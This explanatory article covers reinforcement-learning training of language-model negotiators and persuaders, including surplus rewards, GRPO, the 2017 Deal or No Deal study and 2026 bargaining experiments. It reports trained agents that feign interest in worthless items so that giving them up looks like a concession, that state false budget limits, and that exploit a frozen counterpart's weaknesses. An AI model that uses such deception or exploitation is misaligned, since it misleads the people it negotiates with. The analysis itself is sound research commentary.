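# Training language models to negotiate and persuade with reinforcement learning

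## What does it mean to train a language model to negotiate or persuade?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, and writes by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a rule or a judge scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since at least 2017, researchers have combined the two to build agents that haggle over a price, settle the terms of a contract or try to change someone's mind over a whole conversation.

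Language models may soon sell on behalf of companies and buy on behalf of customers, according to *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026). Ordinary chat models may not be suited to this work. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) attributes their failures to earlier training that favours fluency and agreeableness, whereas a negotiator has to hold to a numerical limit through many rounds of pressure.

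### Bargaining with private information

Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100 for a used bicycle and the seller will accept 60 or more. These limits are their reservation prices, and each party knows only its own. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale. The difference of 40 is the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. At a price of 70, the buyer gets 30 of the surplus and the seller gets 10. Writing b for the buyer's reservation price, s for the seller's and p for the agreed price, Bergemann and colleagues define the buyer's share of the surplus as (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's as (p − s)/(b − s). The shares add up to one, so when the parties negotiate only over price, one can increase its share only by reducing the other's.

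Negotiation is hard because both sides have reason to hide their limits. A buyer who admits to being willing to pay up to 100 invites an offer of 99. But if both sides hide their limits, they may hold out so long that they lose a sale that would have suited them. If the seller would accept no less than 110, no price would work, and the right result would be to walk away, which is worth zero to both. Neither side can tell at the outset whether a deal is possible. About 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues built allowed no mutually beneficial deal.

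The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is a poor measure of skill by itself because it counts every agreement, including those in which a buyer with a limit of 100 pays 105. A high deal rate is a good sign only when there is a surplus to divide, since without one, any deal leaves at least one side worse off than no deal.

Measuring results is also a practical problem, because when a chatbot types "$70" in free conversation, the figure might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Recent experiments therefore make the agent attach a formal move to its words. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each message has a private scratchpad, which the software removes before the other side reads anything, then the spoken line, then a move such as an offer to buy at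 $35. A program can compute what each side won from the moves, without a human or model judging the transcript.

When a negotiation covers more than price, as most real ones do, the total value to be divided is no longer constant. Suppose the buyer and seller of a machine have agreed on the price but not on delivery and warranty. Fast delivery is worth 8 points to the buyer, and a long warranty is worth 2. Slow delivery is worth 2 points to the seller, and a short warranty is worth 8.

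| Agreement | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both terms | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Fast delivery, short warranty | 8 + 0 = 8 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Slow delivery, long warranty | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Splitting every difference wastes six points of value, even though it looks fair. Each side does better by giving way on the term it cares less about, which negotiators call logrolling. To find this trade, the parties have to learn each other's priorities, which are also private. A buyer can therefore pretend to care deeply about the warranty, then "give it up" later and ask for something in return.

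Tabacof and Joglekar train sellers on contracts of this type, with seven to ten terms. The two sides always want opposite things on some terms, while on the others each side's preferred level is drawn independently. Each side also has private weights for how much every term matters. The seller's score is where the final contract falls between the worst (0) and the best (1) it could have signed.

### When no price measures success

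Persuasion has no such scale. It succeeds when the persuadee comes to believe or decide what the persuader wants, and a researcher who wants to reward that change has to find a proxy for it.

One way to measure persuasion is by an observable decision. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng et al. (2026) have the persuader ask for a charitable donation. The reward combines agreement to donate and the final donation, with a penalty if the persuadee changes its mind. The benchmark *Ψ-Bench* (2026) instead has another language model judge the transcript and give a score after each exchange. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) take three measurements of the simulated persuadee's state of mind at every turn, using the probabilities that the persuadee model computes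 before it writes anything.

All of these measures have gaps. A donation can be observed, but it doesn't show whether the donor came to believe anything. A judge model's score is based only on the text of the conversation. Probabilities inside a model are available only when the persuadee is a model, so that method cannot score a conversation with a person. Persuasion also differs from bargaining in that a belief can move towards the truth or away from it, while a price is neither true nor false. A reward for the size of the change in belief is the same in either direction.

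### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning needs the task in a standard form, the Markov decision process, and a negotiation fits it fairly naturally. Take the bicycle buyer.

- The state is everything the buyer has to go on: the conversation so far, the description of the bicycle and its own limit of 100.
- The action is its next complete message.
- The transition is whatever happens next, which here means that the seller replies and the reply joins the conversation, giving a new state.
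- The reward is a score, for instance the buyer's share of the surplus, and in the simplest designs it arrives only at the end.
- The episode ends when someone accepts, someone quits or the conversation reaches its maximum length.

The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that maps each state to the next message. But the buyer doesn't see the full state, because the seller's limit is hidden. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) therefore classify multi-step tasks as partially observable decision processes.

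Chat assistants learned to follow instructions in a much simpler setting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a "bandit environment" in which the model receives one prompt, writes one response, and gets a reward from a model of human preferences, which ends the episode. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the horizon, or number of steps in an episode, is one. The model has no reply to anticipate and no later turn in which an early concession could help it.

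Rating single replies can mislead in a negotiation even if the raters are careful. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price. The message looks bad on its own, but it may be the best one in the conversation if it starts a strategy that ends in a better sale. Similarly, when a chatbot answers a question with a question, a rater cannot know whether that was wise without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot used it. Lang and colleagues therefore ask for a preference between two whole conversations.

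A common shortcut is to train the model only on the final reply in a recorded conversation, treating all the earlier turns as fixed context. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) points out that these earlier turns come from a dataset during training but from the model itself in use, so the model ends up in conversations unlike the ones it learned from. For example, a model trained this way to act as a buyer gets no practice at continuing a negotiation that began with its own opening offer.

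Papers in this field often describe the task as "long-horizon", which in practice means something like 5 to 25 turns, where a turn is one complete message by one party. This is long only compared with single-turn tasks. Zeng et al. stop at 10 turns. Liu, Chen and colleagues allow six rounds with a message from each side, or 12 turns, and the multi-turn test in *Ψ-Bench* has the same length. Bergemann and colleagues allow ten rounds. Tabacof and Joglekar have the longest negotiations covered here, at 12 rounds or 24 turns. Many conversations finish well before these limits.

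### How a score changes the model

The update uses a policy-gradient method. The model, or policy, holds a number of complete conversations, called rollouts, choosing its words partly at random. A rule scores each rollout. The update then changes the model's weights so that the tokens it wrote in high-scoring rollouts become more probable in the same contexts, and those it wrote in low-scoring rollouts become less probable. Because the model isn't told what it should have said, training can reinforce a good reply only after the model has happened to produce it.

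Raw scores work badly for this. If every deal earns the buyer something, every deal gets reinforced, even poor ones, and the only useful signal is the difference in how strongly each is reinforced. REINFORCE, the policy-gradient algorithm that Williams published in 1992, therefore allows for a baseline, a typical score to subtract from the actual one. The result is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse the rollout did than expected. Zhang and colleagues note that the baseline reduces noise in the updates, which is otherwise one of the method's main weaknesses.

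A baseline can come from a critic, a second model that learns to predict future reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, does without one. The policy attempts the same starting situation several times, and the attempts serve as each other's baseline:

advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

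The bicycle buyer's reward is its share of the surplus. Over four attempts, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.28.

| Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at 70 | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| Deal at 80 | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| Deal at 90 | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| No deal | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The deal at 90 was profitable, but training still discourages it because the same buyer did better on other attempts. If all four attempts had ended without a deal, every difference from the mean would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

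Comparing the attempts is fair only because they all share a starting point. Saving 10 is an excellent result when the surplus is 12 but a poor one when it is 40. Bergemann and colleagues chose GRPO because negotiation results depend so heavily on the item and the private limits. Liu, Chen and colleagues run eight conversations for each of 64 products, 512 in all, before every update.

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in groups whose results barely vary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias. If the four attempts had ended in deals at 79, 80, 81 and 82, the advantages would have been exactly those in the table, even though the best and worst prices differ by only 3. A trivial price difference on one product can therefore change the model as much as the difference between a very good deal and no deal on another.

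Basic GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. In the 70 conversation, the buyer's "Hello" and the offer that secured the price both get +1.34. The counterpart's words get no advantage because the policy did not generate them. Tabacof and Joglekar train a policy to play the seller, so they mask the buyer's words out of the calculation.

### *Deal or No Deal*

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for this field before large language models existed. The researchers, at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech, used small recurrent networks that had no general knowledge of English and learned only from one game.

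In the game, two players divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has a private value for each type of item, set so that the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, some are worth something to both, and the players cannot both get 10. They chat until one of them signals that they have agreed, and then each separately enters the deal. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero. So the game has both of the elements above, competition for items that both players want and room for trades where their values differ.

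Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns and under eight words a turn. People reached an agreement in 80% of them and scored 6.0 points on average.

Training began with imitation. The network learned to predict the dialogue token by token from one player's point of view, given that player's values, and then to predict the final division. The trained network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

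The imitation model was then trained with reinforcement learning by talking to a copy of itself. After each conversation, REINFORCE updated the model's weights based on the points it had scored, with a running average of past scores as the baseline. A discount made words near the end of the conversation count somewhat more. This stage took 4,086 simulated conversations.

The counterpart in those conversations was frozen. When Lewis and colleagues let both copies learn, the dialogues drifted away from human language. Facebook's announcement of the work, *Deal or no deal*, attributed this to the agents developing their own language for negotiating. The score depends only on how the items are divided, so two models that learn together can end up using any code that works for both, whether or not it is English.

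The remedy had two parts. Freezing the counterpart at the imitation stage meant that the learner could gain only by writing things that a model of human speech would respond to. And after every four reinforcement updates, Lewis and colleagues made one ordinary imitation update on the human dialogues, to pull the learner back. Some drift remained. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real human messages, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on the test dialogues, though the paper notes that this could partly reflect a change in strategy and not worse English. (Lewis and colleagues call the procedure self-play. Since one copy never learned, it was practice against a frozen counterpart; later projects have returned to training both sides.)

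Today's standard form of GRPO guards against drift by penalizing the learner as its probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The penalty is not always enough. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one of their small seller models with this penalty and against frozen buyers, at ten times the usual learning rate. It still leaked fragments of its machine-readable offers into 92% of its messages and began 53% of them with "I appreciate".

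Lewis and colleagues also let some agents look ahead during the conversation. Before each message, the agent drafted 10 candidates, simulated five complete continuations of the dialogue for each, and sent the candidate with the best average score. The researchers then tested four versions against the imitation model and against people who believed their partners were human. The scores below give the agent's score first and its partner's second, and count a failed negotiation as zero.

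| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Deal rate | Score against people | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 v 5.5 | 88% | 4.7 v 5.8 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 v 4.2 | 90% | 4.3 v 5.0 | 67% |
| Look-ahead | 7.3 v 5.1 | 93% | 5.2 v 5.4 | 72% |
| Both | 8.3 v 4.2 | 94% | 4.6 v 4.2 | 57% |

The trained agent easily beat the model it had practised on, but did much less well with people. Lewis and colleagues present the work as the first in which dialogue agents of this kind, trained by reinforcement learning, outperform their imitation-trained versions in negotiations with humans. That holds for the deals that people accepted, where the average score rose from 6.2 to 6.4 with reinforcement learning, and to 8.0 with look-ahead added. Over all conversations, neither agent outscored the imitation model, which averaged 4.7. The agent with reinforcement learning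 alone averaged 4.3, and the one with look-ahead averaged 4.6. The latter beat its human partners mainly by leaving them with less. Facebook told the public that the model "negotiates until it achieves a successful outcome", which is hard to reconcile with a deal rate of 57%.

The paper argues convincingly that the agents had learned to repeat the same demand in slightly different words because the imitation model eventually accepted it. People often preferred zero points to giving in. The agents also learned to open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, those words usually came just before the end, so the imitation model predicted no further argument. People found this frustrating. Both habits exploited weaknesses in the imitation model that human partners did not share.

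The study is best known for another of the agent's habits, which was to ask for items it didn't value and later give them up. In one transcript the agent valued the two hats at 5 points each, and the four books and the ball at nothing. It first offered the human the ball in exchange for everything else, and the human refused. The agent then said that it needed the hats and the human could have the rest, and the human accepted. The agent scored 10 out of 10 and the human 6. Because the agent had seemed to want the books, giving them up looked like a concession. A human who knew the books were worth nothing to the agent might have held out for one of the hats.

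Nobody had programmed this, and the human players in the training data were generally honest. Lewis and colleagues conclude that their agents had "learnt to deceive" simply by pursuing their goals, and add that deceit requires forming hypotheses about what the other party believes. The evidence that the agents formed such hypotheses is thin. The paper reports "numerous cases" without a count, and the transcript comes from the agent with look-ahead as well as reinforcement learning, so the contribution of training alone is unknown. An agent that asks for nearly everything and then drops whatever earns it no points would produce the same conversation, and mislead the human just as much, without any idea of what the human believes.

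## What happens when a negotiator is rewarded for the surplus it wins?

Lewis and colleagues rewarded small networks for points in a game of books, hats and balls. In April 2026, two research groups rewarded modern language models for the share of the surplus they won when haggling over real products, a measure closer to profit. One group's buyer learned to take most of the surplus. The other group's agents learned by imitation to hold out for better prices, but reinforcement learning then undid almost all of that change.

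### A reward computed from the price

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate*, Liu and colleagues train a buyer. It has a private budget, which is its reservation price, and the seller has a private cost. If they agree on a price, the buyer's reward is

reward = (budget − price) ÷ |budget − cost|

clipped to lie between −1 and 1. Where a surplus exists, this is the buyer's share of it, so the bicycle bought at 70 again earns 0.75. Paying the whole budget gives 0, and buying at cost gives 1. A conversation that ends without a deal also scores 0, whether someone quit or the turns ran out. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the reply format, the software stops the conversation and gives it −1.

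Dividing by the gap puts a $10 book and a $400 Christmas tree on the same scale. It also requires the seller's cost, which the buyer never sees. The training software can compute the reward only because the researchers assigned both limits, so nobody could compute it for a negotiation with a stranger.

The vertical bars matter when the cost exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 60 and the cost is 80. A deal at 80 scores −20 ÷ 20 = −1. A deal at 90 would score −1.5, which clipping raises to −1. Because the seller never goes below its cost, any deal scores −1, and the buyer does best by walking away, which scores 0.

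Each of the buyer's replies contains hidden reasoning, then a spoken line, then a binding move: an offer, a rejection, an acceptance or a decision to quit. An acceptance has to copy the seller's last formal offer exactly, so the buyer cannot change the price while accepting.

The seller is a frozen copy of the buyer's starting model, Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters. The software intercepts any move that would sell below cost. Without this check, the buyer might have learned to provoke arithmetic mistakes in the seller, much as Lewis and colleagues' agents learned to wear down their imitation model. The buyer could still exploit a seller that gives in too easily at prices above its cost.

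### Four phases of learning

Liu and colleagues took 930 products from a dataset of Amazon price histories, using 802 for training and 128 for testing. Training took 60 updates, or about 30,700 negotiations. They used no imitation stage and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

At first the buyer opened with offers close to its budget, and sometimes above it. The −1 penalty ended the overspending within a few updates. The buyer's opening offers also fell steeply over the first 12 updates, because lower openings led to lower prices. Negotiation researchers call such an opening an anchor because it tends to pull the final price towards it.

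Between updates 12 and 20, the buyer bargained too aggressively. Sellers kept refusing, conversations grew longer, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point of the run. The average reward stalled because a few excellent deals offset a growing number of failed ones, which earned zero. As a hypothetical example, an opening that wins 90% of the surplus but closes only 40% of deals earns 0.36 on average, while a milder one that wins 60% and closes 90% earns 0.54. Between updates 20 and 30, the buyer became less aggressive and the deal rate recovered.

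After update 30 the opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90%. Over the whole run, the average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.826 in scenarios with a surplus. In scenarios without one, it rose from −0.438 towards zero, as the buyer learned to quit.

Liu and colleagues interpret the last phase as the buyer starting to persuade. In their view, it could make tough offers because it had learned to keep the seller talking. The training curves are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the buyer learned which sequence of prices this seller tends to accept. Replacing the dialogue with neutral phrases while keeping the offers the same could distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

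### New products and tougher sellers

The trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.766 on the 128 test products, with four negotiations for each. The best model without this training, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, averaged 0.402. Both reached a deal in 92% of negotiations, so the difference in reward came from the prices. The trained buyer won 84% of the surplus in its deals, while GPT-5.4 won 44%. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the trained buyer's own family, scored 0.112.

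Those products were new, but the buyer had trained with the same seller. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried GPT-5.4 as the seller, along with three hostile versions of the training seller, made by adding a paragraph to its instructions. One begs for a higher price, one insults the buyer, and one refuses nearly every offer. The table shows each buyer's average reward, with its deal rate in brackets.

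| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer | Untrained Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.766 (92%) | 0.402 (92%) | 0.013 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 (75%) | 0.182 (91%) | −0.274 (61%) |
| Begging | 0.695 (77%) | 0.380 (89%) | −0.017 (59%) |
| Insulting | 0.499 (73%) | 0.227 (64%) | −0.158 (35%) |
| Unyielding | 0.117 (40%) | 0.026 (7%) | −0.369 (1%) |

The GPT-5.4 buyer's scores against the insulting and unyielding sellers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 0.126 and −0.001 for the same tests. The trained buyer scores well above GPT-5.4 on either set of figures.

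Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the trained buyer lost a quarter of the deals it could have made. Dividing reward by deal rate suggests that it took more than half of the surplus in the deals it did make, while the GPT-5.4 buyer took about a fifth. (The paper reports 0.408 as both the trained buyer's reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals, but the two can't be equal with a deal rate of 75%.) The buyer gained more from its larger share than it lost in failed deals, but the two parties together were worse off, because the seller also lost a sale in each failed negotiation, which the buyer's reward doesn't count.

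GPT-5.4 scored 0.380 against the seller that begged and 0.402 against the one that didn't, a smaller drop than the trained buyer's. These scores give little support to the paper's claim that "artificial empathy" explains the weaker results of general-purpose models against the begging seller.

### The $30 limit

One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model, acting as the buyer, opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the model offered $56 and added that this was its maximum budget. The seller accepted, so the buyer won none of the surplus.

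The trained model, acting as the buyer, opened at $10, citing a tight budget. The seller replied that it couldn't go below $30. The buyer offered $25, and the seller asked for $35. The buyer's hidden reasoning included the fact that $35 was still under its budget of $56, but it offered $30 with the message "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The price was $26 below the buyer's budget, which gave the buyer a reward of 26 ÷ 32.76, or about 0.79.

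The buyer could have gone $26 higher. The false limit seems to have helped, since the seller mentions the buyer's cap in its hidden reasoning just before it accepts. The reward does not depend on whether the dialogue is true. The seller, which had no reinforcement learning for negotiation, had also misstated its limit, so training did not introduce bluffing into these conversations. A later section discusses whether a false "final offer" counts as deception.

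The $10 opening matches an example in the buyer's instructions, a sample reply in which a shopper on a tight budget offers $10 for an apple listed at $15. The trained model made the same plea and the same $10 offer for a $70 cologne. The paper's account suggests that the strategy emerged during training, but in this conversation at least, training seems to have strengthened a line that was already in the prompt.

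### Hard bargaining without training

Bergemann and colleagues found in a tournament that some models bargain hard without any of this training. Their software also keeps binding offers separate from talk by giving the agent different functions for making an offer, answering one and sending a message. Another function looks up the product's past prices, and the agent can call up to three functions in a turn. The seller always names the first price.

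Five models took part, all from 2025 or earlier. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, 400 with a surplus and 200 without, for 15,000 negotiations in all. The results below are for the products with a surplus, and shares are measured over completed deals.

| Model | Share as buyer | Deal rate as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as seller |
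|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 won the largest share as both buyer and seller, and also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly, giving up an average of 55% of its remaining margin each round. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, won the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

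Bergemann and colleagues describe o3's approach as price discrimination, charging each customer as much as that customer will pay. The seller opens with a high price and lowers it until the buyer stops resisting. As a seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself. Five models are too few to establish that this style causes the better results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest seller to lower its price, and it had the second-largest share of the surplus but the lowest deal rate, which is the trade-off one would expect.

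In negotiations over the 200 products without a surplus, this pressure can lead a weaker counterpart to accept a loss. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. The average across all five sellers was 5% with o3 and at most 0.4% with any other buyer. As a buyer, o3 itself almost never overpaid.

### When reinforcement learning undid the gains

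Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. First, they had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with itself, and used supervised fine-tuning to teach the Qwen3 models to reproduce each of its turns. Second, they trained the models with GRPO against a frozen GPT-4.1, randomly assigning the learner to buy or sell.

The researchers ran 19,200 negotiations, testing each version in both roles against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not an opponent in training. In the table, the first figure is the learner's share of the surplus in its deals with GPT-4.1, and the second is the deal rate where a surplus existed.

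| Learner | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 22%, 70% | 41%, 86% | 20%, 70% |
| 8B seller | 33%, 80% | 61%, 70% | 32%, 78% |
| 14B buyer | 23%, 97% | 45%, 72% | 22%, 96% |
| 14B seller | 39%, 97% | 58%, 49% | 40%, 99% |

Imitation raised every share, nearly doubling most of them. It also lowered the deal rate, except for the 8B buyer, which started out so weak that it improved on both measures. Reinforcement learning then reversed the changes. Results against o3-mini followed the same pattern.

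Imitation helped most where the original models were weakest. On the cheapest fifth of products, the original 8B buyer won 1.8% of the surplus in its deals with o3-mini, and after imitation it won 31.5%. Bergemann and colleagues infer that imitation taught the model to scale its offers to the item's value, rather than just teaching it particular prices.

To weigh the extra share against the lost deals, we can multiply the share of the surplus by the deal rate. This gives a rough average over all negotiations with a surplus, and the paper ranks the tournament models in the same way. By this measure, imitation helped three of the four learners. It raised the 14B buyer from 0.23 to 0.32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.21. The exception was the 14B seller, which conceded so little after imitation that it failed to close half of its deals. Its score fell from 0.38 to 0.29, and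 reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.40.

### What the reward paid for

The reward in the second stage had four parts:

reward = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

Parsing is the share of the agent's messages that contain a readable function call, and execution is the share of those calls that run. Consistency falls if the agent accepts a deal worse than one it has already turned down, or offers terms worse than those the other side has already refused. Utility is the agent's share of the surplus, which is zero if there is no deal or if the agent makes a deal at a loss.

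An agent that makes no mistakes in form or consistency therefore earns a reward of 1.5 before the result counts. The table compares this agent's reward with the reward that Liu and colleagues used.

| Outcome | Liu and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deal that wins 75% of the surplus | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Deal that wins 5% of the surplus | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| No deal | 0 | 1.5 |
| Deal at a loss, where no surplus exists | −1 | 1.5 |

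Bergemann and colleagues say reinforcement learning taught their agents to close deals because of the last three rows of the reward table. Compared with walking away, any profitable deal scores higher and a deal at a loss scores no lower.

This explanation fits the 14B seller well, because it had been losing half of its deals and raised its average utility by closing them at a lower price. It does not fit the other three learners, whose average utility fell. The zero reward for walking away also cannot be the whole problem, because the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained also got zero for walking away and a positive reward for any profitable deal, yet it became a very hard bargainer.

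The consistency term may be part of the explanation. An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer has never turned anything down, so it cannot contradict itself, whereas one that holds out for eight rounds has many chances to do so. Neither paper tests this. The return to the original figures is also odd because training penalized drifting from the imitation-trained model, which should have made it harder to go back.

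The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the reward alone to account for their opposite results. Liu and colleagues used a larger model, trained it in one role against a copy of itself, set no drift penalty, and used at least ten times the learning rate. Bergemann and colleagues call their training a pilot study.

### What should walking away be worth?

The bottom row of the table shows a clearer fault. When no surplus existed, the original 8B seller sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss in 4% of negotiations. Imitation cut this to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning returned it to 4%. Against o3-mini, the rate went from 4% to 0.25% and then to 6.5%, higher than before any training. The reward had given the model no reason to distinguish selling at a loss from sensibly walking away. But the 14B seller trained on the same reward stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so this flaw in the reward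 allowed bad deals but did not make them inevitable.

Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price. The other experiment suggests this would work. After training with a penalty of −1, the share of test negotiations in which the buyer offered more than its budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

Zero is a sensible reward for walking away, as long as the reservation price reflects the agent's alternatives. If another shop sells the same bicycle for 80, a buyer that values it at 100 should set its limit at 80. A buyer that trains with a limit of 100 learns to accept 90, even when it could pay 80 at the other shop.

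A researcher can also penalize the agent for failing to agree, as a study of model sizes covered in a later section does. This discourages pointless deadlock, but it also penalizes the agent for correctly walking away when there is no surplus. The penalty for a loss-making deal therefore has to be larger than the penalty for no deal, or the agent can improve its score by accepting a small loss.

### Why some good deals are bound to fail

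When a surplus exists and the parties still fail to agree, it is natural to blame their skill. The economists Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know what an item is worth to them. Each sees the other's value as an independent random draw from a known range. The two ranges overlap, and every value within them is possible. Both parties care only about their expected gain. The theorem states that no bargaining procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

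- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Each party, knowing its own value, can expect not to lose by taking part.
- Each party's behaviour is its best response to the other's.
- No outsider adds money.

The result holds for any bargaining rules, including those under which both sides bluff. A mediator could ask both parties for their true values and then make the bluffs they would have made. The outcome would be the same and neither party would have a reason to lie to the mediator, so it is enough to prove the theorem for honest reports.

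For example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A buyer with value v then trades with probability v. That buyer could act like one with a slightly lower value and get the same terms, while valuing the item more. To remove this temptation, a buyer's expected gain has to grow with v at a rate equal to the probability of trading. This makes the gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning sellers need an average of 1/6, so the two sides together need 1/3. The trades create an average gain of only 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

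Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, without a subsidy, the procedure with the largest total gain in this example lets the parties trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. The parties can achieve this with a simple game in which both write down a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the buyer writes two-thirds of its value plus 8.33, and the seller writes two-thirds of its value plus 25.

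If the bicycle buyer's limit is 100 and the seller's is 60, the buyer writes 75, the seller writes 65, and they trade at 70. If the buyer's limit is 70 instead, the buyer writes 55, the seller still writes 65, and there is no sale, even though any price between 60 and 70 would have suited both. Each held out for a price a little better than its limit, which was its best strategy given what it knew, but the surplus was too small to cover both margins. In this example 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so only 16% of the possible gains are lost.

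A trainer who pushes the deal rate towards 100% may therefore be teaching the agent to give too much away. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular failure was unavoidable, and evidence from human bargaining suggests that many could be avoided. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) analysed about 265,000 negotiations that followed wholesale used-car auctions in the United States. In 17% to 24% of them, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, but they failed to agree. These failures cost hundreds of dollars a car on average. Larsen estimates that private information alone would have cost about $9 to $59 under the best possible procedure. The rest came from other causes, perhaps the back-and-forth format or how dealers bargain within it. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2023) estimates that for the median product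 on eBay, 35% of negotiations end without a deal even when the buyer values the item more.

The theorem doesn't explain why the 14B seller closed only 49% of its deals after imitation training. The original model had sold the same products to the same counterpart 97% of the time, so a deal was possible in nearly every case.

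## How can one final result show which turn mattered?

A buyer may write six messages in a negotiation and receive a single score at the end. The score doesn't show which messages helped and which did harm. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each message contributed to the result.

### The same credit for every message

Suppose the bicycle buyer, with a limit of 100 against the seller's 60, negotiates four times from the same start. The rewards average 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so GRPO gives these advantages:

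| Conversation | Result | Reward | Advantage of every buyer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deal at 68 | 0.8 | +1.37 |
| B | Deal at 80 | 0.5 | +0.34 |
| C | No deal | 0.0 | −1.37 |
| D | Deal at 88 | 0.3 | −0.34 |

In conversation A, the buyer opened at 55, then admitted it could pay 100, then pointed out a worn tyre and offered 68, which the seller happened to accept. All three messages get +1.37, so training makes the buyer more likely to reveal its budget. If the buyer in conversation C asked a clever question before the talks collapsed, training discourages the question as strongly as whatever caused the collapse.

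As before, a group teaches the buyer nothing if all four conversations end in deadlock. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Every attempt had the same result in 39% of groups for their smaller model and 31% for the larger one. Such ties are rarer when the reward depends on a price, except among failed negotiations.

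These mistakes largely cancel out over many conversations. If revealing the budget usually leads to worse deals, the message will appear more often in low-scoring rollouts and training will eventually discourage it, but this can take many conversations. Suppose the disclosure lowers the buyer's reward by 0.1 on average, while other factors make rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. For the difference to equal two standard errors, we would need about 72 conversations with the disclosure and 72 without. If we could reduce that standard deviation to 0.1, we would need only eight of each.

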